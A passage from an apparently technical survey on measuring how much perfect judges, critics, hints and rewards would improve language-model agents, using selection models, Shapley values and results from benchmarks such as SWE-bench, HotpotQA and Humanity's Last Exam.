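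With one patch per bug, even a perfect judge could not have raised the success rate above 32.5%, so the judge's gap was 7.4 points. If a wrong patch is no worse than no patch, information about a single patch has no value. In that case, the agent could have recovered all 7.4 points by ignoring the judge, so the entire gap was a value of implementation.

The two-answer example contains a milder case. For the agent that always obeys the 60% judge, the gap is 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. This exceeds the EVPI of 0.3 by 0.02 because the agent obeys a judge it should have ignored.

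To use a score well, the agent needs to know how likely a candidate with that score is to be correct. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines this probability formally. The highest-scoring candidate is not always the most likely to be correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar found that submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many judges succeeded about 43% of the time, while choosing an answer with a single call to one language-model judge succeeded 46% to 49% of the time. On a set of maths problems, choosing by the combined score worked better.

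An agent may also fail to use the oracle's information, which makes the gap too small. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) put oracle hints into an agent's prompt and warn that language models do not always follow such instructions.

The policy's gap is a value of control.

### A model of selecting from several candidates

A simple model shows how the two gaps relate. Suppose that each of *N* candidates is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Coverage is then *C* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If there is a right candidate, the judge finds it with probability *q*. Otherwise the agent picks at random, and its pick is right with probability *p*. Performance is:

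*J* = *qC* + (1 − *q*)*p*

With *p* = 0.3, *N* = 4 and *q* = 0.4, coverage is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760, and *J* is 0.4 × 0.760 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.484. The four cells are:

| | Existing judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 0.484 | 0.760 |
| Perfect policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The judge's gap of 0.276 meets the conditions for a value of information. Without a judge, the agent's success rate would be 0.30. A perfect judge would raise it by 0.460, which is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The existing judge already provides 0.184 of that gain, leaving 0.276.

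The policy's gap is 0.516, which is the agent's entire shortfall. The two gaps sum to 0.792, which is more than the shortfall, so they cannot be shares of it. They overlap because either a perfect judge or a perfect policy would fix the cases where the agent had a right candidate but picked a wrong one. In this model, a perfect judge adds nothing once the policy is perfect.

In 24.0% of cases there is no right candidate, and in 27.6% there is one but the agent does not pick it. Sorting the failures by cause in this way makes the judge responsible for just over half of them, even though the policy's gap is nearly twice as large as the judge's. Both calculations are correct. The count by cause includes under the policy only the failures that would remain with a perfect judge, while the policy's gap includes every failure that a perfect policy would prevent.

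Real components overlap too. According to *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), planning can prevent errors that a later check would have caught. *Variation in Verification* compares the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the larger model's lead shrank by 76%, so a good judge could also provide most of the stronger policy's benefit.

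Rearranging the formula gives *q* = (*J* − *p*)/(*C* − *p*), so researchers can estimate *q* from three measurements. It is the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge captures. For Hou's judges, *q* was 57% with a tenth of verdicts reversed and 14% with three tenths reversed. For the checklist that Raghavendra and colleagues used to choose patches, it was 56%.

### Why equal improvements favour the policy

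Perfect components are not for sale, so it is natural to ask what a partial improvement would gain. In the model, the agent's failure rate is:

1 − *J* = *q*(1 − *p*)ᴺ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

The term *q*(1 − *p*)ᴺ covers cases where the judge would have found a correct candidate but there was none. The term (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) covers cases where the judge picks at random and picks a wrong candidate. Suppose a developer can halve either the policy's error rate, 1 − *p*, or the judge's, 1 − *q*.

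Halving either the policy's or the judge's error rate halves the failures from random picks. Halving the policy's error rate also at least halves the failures from missing candidates, and with four candidates it reduces them to a sixteenth. Halving the judge's error rate increases those failures, because the agent relies on the judge more often and the candidates are no better. Improving the policy therefore prevents more failures. The same is true when both error rates are cut by any other equal fraction, for any number of candidates and any starting error rates, unless the policy is already perfect.

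In the example, halving the policy's error rate raises performance from 0.484 to 0.784, a gain of 0.300. Halving the judge's error rate instead raises performance to 0.622, a gain of 0.138.

Setting priorities requires costs as well as a ranking of gaps, so the ranking alone doesn't show that developers should always work on policies. The ranking is the same for every agent that fits the model, so it isn't evidence about any particular agent. Choosing by the ranking also assumes that halving one error rate is as hard as halving the other. If halving the judge's error rate costs less than 46% as much as halving the other, work on the judge gives the larger gain for the money.

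### How the gap depends on tasks, samples and policies

The model assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which can greatly overstate coverage. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a set of 128 maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. The actual figure is 61%, because Llama almost never solves 44 of the problems. Under the same assumption, the average success rate of 20.9% in Hou's data would give a coverage of more than 99.9% with 32 attempts, but the measured coverage is 77%.

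Unequal difficulty also shrinks the judge's gap. Suppose *p* is 0.6 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, so the average is still 0.3. With four candidates, coverage falls from 0.760 to 0.487, and the gap falls from 0.276 to 0.112. Researchers should therefore measure coverage directly instead of calculating it from an average success rate.

More work by the policy may not raise coverage either. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a test on 500 questions about videos in which a model could zoom in, crop images and retrieve more frames. The share of questions with at least one correct candidate did not change.

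The judge's gap depends on how many candidates the agent samples. In the simple model it equals (1 − *q*)(*C* − *p*). With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.4, it is zero for one candidate, 0.276 for four and 0.42 for 32. Iyengar derives a more detailed formula for a judge that accepts or rejects each candidate. The agent then picks at random from the accepted candidates. As the number of samples grows, the success rate on a task levels off at the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

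For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and 30% of candidates are right. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability 0.27, and both wrong and accepted with probability 0.14, so the agent can never succeed more than 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, of the time. With a perfect judge, the success rate would approach 100% as the number of samples grows, so the judge's gap grows with the number of samples even though the judge and the policy stay the same.

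Improving the policy can make the judge's gap larger or smaller. With four candidates and *q* = 0.4, the gap is only 0.08 when *p* is 0.05, because the candidates seldom include a correct one. The gap peaks at 0.28 when *p* is about 0.37, then shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. A judge that seems unimportant with a weak policy may therefore become a serious limitation as the policy improves.

The model also holds *q* fixed when the policy changes, but *Variation in Verification* found that stronger policies tend to make errors that are harder to catch. Iyengar found that the unit tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

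A fall in *q* can cancel much of the gain from a better policy. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and *q* stays at 0.4, performance rises from 0.484 to 0.675. If *q* also falls to 0.2, performance rises only to 0.588. Testing with a perfect policy can't reveal this problem, because a perfect policy makes no errors for the judge to miss.

Recalibrating a reward model's score threshold sometimes helps, though unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models on maths problems and found that, with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When the threshold was adjusted so that both models' right answers passed equally often, only 9 did. Part of the apparent loss in judging ability therefore came from a badly chosen threshold.

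### The captioning experiment

The image-captioning experiment by Nushi and colleagues was an early use of this method, although Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick had already put people in the place of components in 2011. For 1,000 images, people rated the captions before and after each correction:

| Component corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
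| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The separate gains sum to 27.5 points, slightly less than the gain from correcting everything at once. The components may still have interacted, because overlap between some corrections could have offset reinforcement between others.

The components seem to have interacted. The detector's word list contained nouns for objects and verbs for activities. Correcting only the nouns raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, which was higher than when both were corrected. Correcting only the verbs lowered the share to 57.1%, because the language model could not always turn the right verbs into a sensible sentence, as in "A woman holding an office". A better detector would therefore have been more useful with a better language model.

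The measured gain from replacing the reranker with people is probably smaller than a perfect judge would have achieved. The language model produced 500 captions per image, but people saw only the ten that the existing reranker had ranked highest. For 19.2% of images, most people found no good caption among the ten, so any judge choosing from that list could succeed on at most 80.8% of images. The captions people chose satisfied the raters for 73.6% of images, which is less than a perfect judge could have achieved with the same ten. A judge searching all 500 captions might have done better still.

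Nushi and colleagues also suggest simulating imperfect improvements by feeding only some of the human corrections back into the system. This would be closer to what a real project might achieve, but would not show how much the project would cost.

### Missing options and masked components

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, applied oracle substitution to an agent that contains no language model. The agent invests in ten simulated assets whose returns depend on whether the market is booming, stagnant or in crisis. It cannot observe the market's state, so a detector estimates it. A generator then simulates possible returns, a judge accepts or rejects the simulations, and an allocator chooses a portfolio. Alzahrani measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

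Alzahrani first calculated how much an investor could gain by knowing the market's state perfectly. The baseline was the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, chosen without knowing the state, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78. An investor who knew the state but could only switch between the two portfolios raised this ratio by 0.07, while one who could hold a different portfolio in each state raised it by 0.28. Both gains had a margin of error of 0.08. The two investors had the same information, but the first had fewer ways to use it. An experiment that gives an agent too few options can therefore make useful information appear to have almost no value.

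The 0.28 may overstate what the information was worth. The baseline investor could only mix two portfolios, so some of the gain may have come from the informed investor's wider choice. Separating the two effects would require comparison with an investor who has the same wide choice but does not know the market's state.

Alzahrani proves that neither more information nor more options can lower the best achievable performance. But adding options can make information either more or less valuable. In the two-answer example, the option to decline made it worthwhile to know whether a right answer was present. An option to submit both answers would remove the benefit of a perfect judge, because the agent would succeed 80% of the time with or without the judge. A judge's gap may therefore differ between an agent that must submit one patch and an agent that can submit several.

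Alzahrani next replaced components inside the agent. When the generator received the true market state instead of the detector's estimate, the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15, even though the detector was poor at recognising crises. The generator masked the benefit of better detection because, even with the true state as input, its simulated returns reproduced only 29% of the real difference between booms and crises.

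In a related experiment, the agent bypassed the generator and used past returns from the same market state instead. Its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.47 to 1.14, which identified the generator as a bottleneck. Alzahrani did not test whether a better detector would help once the generator was fixed, and classes that question as unresolved. A large gain from replacing a component shows that the component was limiting the agent, but the absence of a gain shows little if another component could have masked the benefit.

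A weak policy can also hide an improvement in the judge, and a weak judge can hide an improvement in the policy. A perfect judge gains nothing if no candidate is right, as with the six failed patches for django-14315. A judge that picks at random can hide a policy's improvement in coverage. The policy in the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. If it changes to succeed 30% of the time on every task, coverage with four candidates rises from 0.487 to 0.760, but a random pick still succeeds 30% of the time, so the improvement is visible only with a better judge.

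### Testing combinations

Researchers can look for overlap and masking with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of existing and replacement components. Two components need four runs, and three need eight. Nushi and colleagues reported five of the eight combinations for their captioning system.

Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of keeping or replacing each of three outputs of the market agent's generator. Replacing only the average returns raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.020, and replacing only the set of simulated scenarios raised it by 0.079. Replacing both raised it by 0.221. Replacing the third output, the covariances between assets, made almost no difference. Testing each output separately would have missed more than half of the joint gain. However, with only six simulated markets, Alzahrani could not rule out that the effects add up.

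A Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, summarises such results in one number per component. Imagine replacing the components one after another and recording what each adds when its turn comes. The Shapley value is a component's average contribution over all possible orders. For component *i* out of *n*, the formula is:

φᵢ = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

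Here *S* is any set of the other components, |*S*| is the number of components in it, and *v*(*S*) is performance when the components in *S* have been replaced.

Two components can be perfected in only two orders. In the model of selection, perfecting the judge first gives gains of 0.276 for the judge and 0.240 for the policy, which matches the count of failures by cause. Perfecting the policy first gives 0.516 for the policy and nothing for the judge. The Shapley values average the gains over both orders, which gives 0.138 for the judge and 0.378 for the policy. These sum to the total shortfall of 0.516, so they avoid the double counting in the substitution gaps.

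The replacements need not be perfect. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split language-model agents into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small language model running every module, then substituted the model under test in all 16 combinations of modules. The resulting Shapley values measure the effects of upgrades that a developer could make.

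A component's average effect, such as its Shapley value, can differ substantially from its effect in a particular system. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, adding or removing each one rather than perfecting it. On HotpotQA, the Shapley value of reflection, a prompt that asks the agent to evaluate its own work, was close to zero for an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model. But in ten repeated runs, adding reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.233 to 0.193. Adding it to an agent that also had instructions for step-by-step reasoning left the score almost unchanged. In a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model, adding reflection to tools raised the score.

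Interactions between components do not always dominate. Liu found that a model in which each component made a fixed contribution, regardless of the others, explained 92% of the variation among the 32 agents. Much of that came from tools, since agents with tools scored 0.204 on average and those without scored 0.043. Finding this out took a lot of testing, because each extra component doubles the number of combinations.

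A developer deciding what to improve next starts with the existing policy and judge. In the model, perfecting the judge from there gains 0.276. The judge's Shapley value is only half that because it also averages in the case where the policy is already perfect, so even an exact Shapley value may not be the number the developer needs.

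## Perfect substitutes in running language-model agents

Developers can change how an agent chooses among its answers, when a critic interrupts it and what hints it receives, all without retraining its policy. Researchers have tried perfect substitutes for each of these. Some raised success rates by more than 40 percentage points, some made no difference, and some correct hints made agents worse.

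### Choosing among finished attempts

Coverage shows what a perfect judge of finished attempts would achieve. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, three models each attempted every task once. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the attempts in pairs to choose a winner.

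*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) reports similar figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Four agents answer each question, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro but reasoning in different ways. For example, one debates its answer with a critic, while another samples eight answers and keeps one. The same model then chooses among the four answers.

| Task | Attempts | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
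|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 56.0% | 43% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with web search | 4 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 64.6% | 30% |

The last column shows the gain from the judge's choice as a share of the gain from a perfect choice, both measured against an average attempt. Each of these judges captured less than half of the possible gain, while the checklist that Raghavendra and colleagues used captured 56%.

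An average attempt is a weak baseline when the attempts come from different sources. A developer with no judge would use the best of the three coding models rather than pick one at random. That model, Claude Opus 4.5, solves 76.8% of the bugs alone. Perfect information about the three patches would add 7.6 percentage points to that, and the real judge added only 1.4. The best of the four exam agents answered 57.2% of the questions correctly with web search. Running the other three and choosing among the answers added 1.2 points out of a possible 7.4.

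A judge may also have more information than its scores show. The usual method is to prompt a language model for a score and take the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They tested both methods 100 times on a pair of attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. With a five-point scale, the usual method produced a tie 88 times. Averaging on the same scale ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With a 20-point scale, averaging ranked the correct attempt higher 77 times.

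The model received no new information about the attempts, so the improvement came from making better use of what it had already computed. The effect was smaller on a wider sample of Terminal-Bench attempts, where a finer scale raised the share of pairs the judge ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

### When the candidates disagree

Kankariya and Arık also sorted the exam questions by how many different answers the four agents gave. These are the results for a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, without web search:

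| Different answers | Questions | Coverage | Chosen answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 718 | 52.6% | 35.9% |
| 3 | 321 | 38.6% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 208 | 20.7% | 5.8% |

When all four answers differed, the judge did hardly better than a random pick, which would have been right 5.2% of the time. Improving the judge on these questions could recover only about 30 of the 200 or so correct answers that it passed over. About 120 of them came from questions with just two different answers.

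In the largest group of failures, nearly 580 questions, all four agents gave the same wrong answer, so a judge choosing among their answers could not have picked a correct one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, as expected of agents that share one model.

The judge sometimes chose a correct answer over a more popular wrong one, which a majority vote can't do. It did so on 56 of the 170 questions where one of the agents was right but a wrong answer got more votes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did so on 58 of 140. Kankariya and Arık describe this as a net gain in accuracy of more than two points, but their calculation doesn't subtract any cases where the judge overruled a correct majority.

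### Correlation with the truth

Developers often know how well a judge's scores correlate with the truth before they know how much the judge will help. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that, under certain assumptions, this correlation equals the share of a perfect judge's gain that the real judge achieves.

Let *G* be a candidate's true quality and *P* the judge's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Then:

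*G* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

*Z* is normal noise that is independent of the scores. The agent samples *N* candidates and picks the one with the highest *P*. Picking by score leaves the average of *Z* at zero, so the chosen candidate's expected quality is ρ times the expected maximum of *N* scores. A perfect judge would pick the candidate with the highest *G*. True quality has the same distribution as the scores, so the expected quality of that pick equals the expected maximum of *N* scores. The real judge therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the perfect judge's gain, whatever the number of candidates.

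For example, the best of four candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing with a judge that has a correlation of 0.5 gains only 0.51. Gaining 1.03 with this judge would take about 31 candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar give a simpler formula, *N* to the power 1/ρ², which here gives 256 candidates. It holds only when *N* is very large, and they warn that it can overstate the number needed by as much as 24-fold when *N* is 16 or less.

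The judge's scores have to correlate with success among attempts at the same task. If the scores separate easy tasks from hard ones but not good attempts from bad ones, they will correlate with success across a whole benchmark and still be useless for selecting an attempt.

Real judges can do worse or better than the rule predicts. In an experiment with small computer programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect judge's result with 4,096 candidates. Language models judging code had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the perfect result with 32 candidates. One reason is that selection depends only on which candidate comes top, and a judge can get that right while scoring the rest badly. Another is that Reddy M and Karmakar divide the quality of the judge's pick by the quality of the perfect judge's pick, which gives the judge credit for success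 that a random pick would also have had.

A version of the rule based on ranks instead of raw scores did much better. It predicted the language-model judges' results with a median error of about 4%.

The normal model also can't produce a decline, because in it adding candidates always helps when the correlation is positive. In the simplest of the program experiments, the learned judge's picks improved until there were about 512 candidates and then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, its picks passed 10% of the checks on average, while picks made by running the programs passed 83%. A high correlation on ordinary candidates therefore doesn't guarantee good picks when the judge searches through thousands. Measuring the chosen candidate's success with as many candidates as the agent will use avoids this problem.

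### Interrupting an agent in mid-task

A judge can also monitor the agent as it works and intervene when failure looks likely. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict from an agent's latest step whether the whole attempt would fail. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the system either undid the step and let the agent try again, or kept the step and added a warning.

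The critic predicted failure well. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gives a random step from a failed attempt a higher risk than a random step from a successful one 94% of the time. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, but none had appeared in training.

Its effect on the agents was much less impressive. This table gives success rates on HotpotQA when the system undid risky steps:

| Policy | No critic | Real critic | Perfect failure prediction | Perfect choice between two runs |
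|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 points. All the losses that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen-3-8B had correctly given "Gweilo" as a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead and was marked wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 often got stuck in a cycle of interruptions and ran out of steps. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

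Three rates determine whether interruptions help. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Let *r* be the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and *d* the share of the original successes that become failures. The critic adds *pr* to the success rate and takes away (1 − *p*)*d*, so the change is:

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* + *pd* > *d*, which gives the condition:

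*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

The critic's accuracy affects the formula's result only through *r* and *d*, which also depend on how the agent reacts to being interrupted.

Vasudev and colleagues tested the condition on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so interruptions should help. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, and the critic helped because the agent had so few successes to disrupt.

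The same scarcity makes the pilot imprecise, because an agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes per run from which to estimate *d*. Some of the measured recoveries and disruptions are also due to chance, since an agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next without a critic.

With perfect failure prediction, the system interrupts only attempts that would otherwise fail, so *d* is zero and the gain is *pr*, which was between 4.0 and 7.7 points on HotpotQA. This gain is the value of perfect information for a system that can only interrupt or do nothing. For MiniMax-M2.1, it is 4.0 points, even though the perfect predictor beats the real critic by 29.5 points. The other 25.5 points are a value of implementation, because the developers could get them by switching the critic off.

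Choosing perfectly between two complete runs gained more, between 6.7 and 11.0 points. Both figures count tasks that the agent failed at first and solved on another try. For all three policies, a fresh run solved more of the failed tasks than an interruption did, so interruptions were a poor remedy even when well timed. A fresh run uses more compute, and a real judge would capture only part of its gain.

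A larger critic is unlikely to change this. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 14 billion parameters, and it predicted failure slightly less well than the one with 0.6 billion, probably because there was too little varied training data. They also tested interrupting the agent at random times, at the same rate as the critic. Qwen-3-8B then succeeded on 49% of the questions, compared with 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 57% with no interruptions. With 100 questions, the difference between 49% and 51% could easily be chance.

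### Perfect hints for the policy

In LUMINA, Rakhsha and colleagues gave perfect help to the component that acts. They built three artificial environments in which a program can always calculate a best next move:

- In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list, working from left to right, until it matches a target.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes.

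A planning oracle gave the agent its next goal, and a state-tracking oracle described its current situation. A history-pruning oracle deleted the record of earlier steps, leaving only the description of the current situation.

None of the oracles used facts that the models lacked, so the hints would not have helped an ideal reasoner. The gains therefore measure how much the models failed to work out on their own.

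Those failures depended on the environment. In GridWorld, the planning hint raised the success rate of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, from 38% to 75%, while the state hint raised it only to 43%. In TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it has explored, the state hint raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 49% to 93%, compared with 65% for the planning hint.

Pruning could help or harm, depending on the size of the model. The table shows success with the state hint alone, then with the state hint and pruning:

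| Model | ListWorld | TreeWorld | GridWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18% → 29% | 29% → 54% | 43% → 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% → 35% | 25% → 46% | 80% → 81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 62% | 85% → 79% | 66% → 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% → 53% | 93% → 66% | 88% → 76% |

Pruning helped every model in ListWorld. In the other two environments, it helped the smaller models or barely changed their performance, and it harmed the larger ones. The larger models also started with higher success rates, which could have explained the difference. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore gave these models harder tasks to equalize the starting rates. On average, pruning still helped the two smaller models and hurt the two larger ones.

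A model can also misuse a hint. GPT-4o solved 68% of the ListWorld tasks with no hints, but only 28% with the planning hint alone. The hint was correct, so the loss came from how the model used it. When GPT-4o already had the state hint and a pruned history, adding the same planning hint raised its success from 62% to 97%. Testing the planning hint alone would have made planning help look harmful. The prompt's worked examples also changed to match the hints, so they may account for part of any difference.

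Small errors also add up over long tasks. In some settings the models almost never finished the task, although they chose the best available step more than 60% of the time. If every step has to be right, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks, and raising that to 99% lets it complete 82%. In ListWorld, a single wrong deletion makes the agent fail the task, so modest improvements in the policy's reliability can be worth a lot.

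### Asking questions and using the answers

Some agents have to gather information by asking questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into action selection (choosing what to ask) and belief tracking (updating the agent's beliefs after each answer). Its tasks include diagnosing a simulated patient and working out a user's preferences by asking the user to compare items.

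To separate the skill of asking questions from that of updating beliefs, Zou and colleagues kept an agent's questions and the answers fixed, and replaced its belief updates with hand-written rules or a stronger model's updates. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. With the agent's own updates, good questions had made little visible difference because the agent did not use the answers. The researchers report correlations, not the change in success, so the experiment does not measure the size of the substitution gap.

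They also did the reverse of adding an oracle by replacing all the patient's answers with "Unknown". The score of an agent without reinforcement learning fell from 41.25 to 30.5, and the score of the agent trained with it fell from 61.0 to 55.5. Training therefore improved the agent's diagnoses but roughly halved what it gained from the patient's answers, from 10.75 points to 5.5.

Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trained agent relied on shortcuts, and they found that it stuck more closely to its initial judgement. The agent may also have learned to infer more from the patient's initial description, in which case the answers contained less new information. Comparing the agent with one that made ideal use of the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

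### A game with exact values

An ideal user's gain from information is usually hard to calculate, but it can be calculated in some games. *When Should a Language Model Change Its Move?* (Chen, 2026) uses Purdue Football Chess, in which chess pieces pass a ball and shoot at goal. An attacker near the goal can aim at one of two targets or disguise the shot, which makes both targets equally likely. For each option, a program calculates the exact chance of scoring against the goalkeeper's best reply. Chen made pairs of positions that differ only in where one defending piece stands, and calculated how much an ideal player would gain from being shown that piece if it were hidden.

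In one pair of positions with published values, moving a pawn by one square raises the chance of scoring with a disguised shot from 24.04% to 33.12%. Aiming at the target on file f scores 25.87% of the time in either position. A player who can't see the pawn and thinks both positions equally likely does best to disguise the shot, which scores 28.58% of the time on average. A player who can see the pawn aims at file f in the first position and disguises the shot in the second, scoring 29.5% of the time on average. Seeing the pawn is therefore worth 0.9 percentage points.

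In another pair, the same pawn move raises a disguised shot's chance of scoring by slightly more, from 60.62% to 70.13%. But aiming at file i scores 98% of the time in both positions, so seeing the pawn is worth nothing.

Information can be worth much more when the options differ sharply. In a passing problem, moving an enemy rook by one square raises a bishop's chance of keeping the ball from 0 to 1, while a knight's chance stays at one half. A player who can't see the rook keeps the ball half the time with either piece. A player who can see it passes to the knight in the first position and the bishop in the second, and keeps the ball 75% of the time, a gain of 25 percentage points.

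Real models can fall far short of an ideal player even when they have all the relevant information. Chen gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the full board and rules, and it solved only 12 of 60 shooting pairs, meaning it chose correctly in both positions. When Chen added the odds of scoring against each of the goalkeeper's replies, it solved 57. The average scoring chance it lost through bad choices fell from 14.2 points to 0.6. An ideal player would gain nothing from these odds because they follow from the board and the rules. Another model, Gemma 4, gained little from them, solving three pairs without them and six with them.

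Gemini did use an unreliable signal well in a simpler test. Chen told it what would happen if a defender tackled each piece, and gave it a scout's report of varying reliability. One pass kept the ball 75% of the time regardless. An ideal player would trust the report only when its reliability was above 75%, and Gemini switched at that point in all 12 comparisons. On the full board, it seems to have more trouble working out the odds than acting on them.

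### Differences between kinds of task

Coding and terminal tasks leave substantial room for better judges. In the attempts that Kwok and colleagues collected, choosing the wrong attempt accounts for 5.6 of the 13.5 percentage points of failure on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 of the 21.8 on SWE-bench. The remaining failures are on tasks that no attempt solved. These shares depend on which attempts are available. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, at least one attempt solved 98.9% of the tasks. With such a varied pool, almost any remaining failure would come from choosing the wrong attempt.

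On Humanity's Last Exam, improving the agents' answers matters more than improving the choice among them. Giving the four agents web search raised the system's success rate by 8.5 points, whereas a perfect judge without web search would have raised it by 6.0. Even with web search, choosing the wrong answer accounts for only 6.2 of the 41.6 points of failure.

For tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as answering a HotpotQA question, comparing complete runs looks more promising than interrupting a run. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't simply start again, and a judge that sees only the finished attempt sees the mistake too late to prevent it. For tasks with such actions, either the policy needs to be reliable at every step or a critic needs to check risky actions before the agent takes them. Whether a critic helps depends on how often the agent fails and how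 well it copes with interruptions, and a pilot on the same kind of task can measure both.

For agents that interview people, it makes sense to test belief tracking before working on the questions, since weak belief tracking can hide any improvement in the questions.

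## Perfect rewards in training

The experiments on running agents did not retrain the policy, but rewards used in training change it. The changed policy makes different attempts, which then receive their own rewards. The measured gain therefore depends on the starting model, how the training algorithm uses rewards and how long training lasts.

### What the training experiment compares

Let *T*(*R*) be the policy that results from training with reward *R*, with the starting model, the algorithm and the amount of training held fixed. The substitution gap in training is then:

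*J*(*T*(oracle reward)) − *J*(*T*(existing reward))

Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each attempt. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

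A perfect reward is of little use on problems that the policy almost never solves. If the policy makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability 0.01, the group contains both a success and a failure only 8% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance is 94%.

Test scores do not fully reveal how much a model can learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of the language model OLMo, saved at different stages of its development, and trained both to do synthetic arithmetic with the same correct reward. Both versions started at 3.5% accuracy, but the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

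### Learned rewards and true rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compared learned rewards with true ones on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the policy trained on the model's reward estimates. In other runs, a program replaced the person and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. A third group of agents trained directly on the true reward.

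With a reward learned from 700 human comparisons, agents performed nearly as well on all the robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons made by a program, they performed slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit for any behaviour usually followed by high reward.

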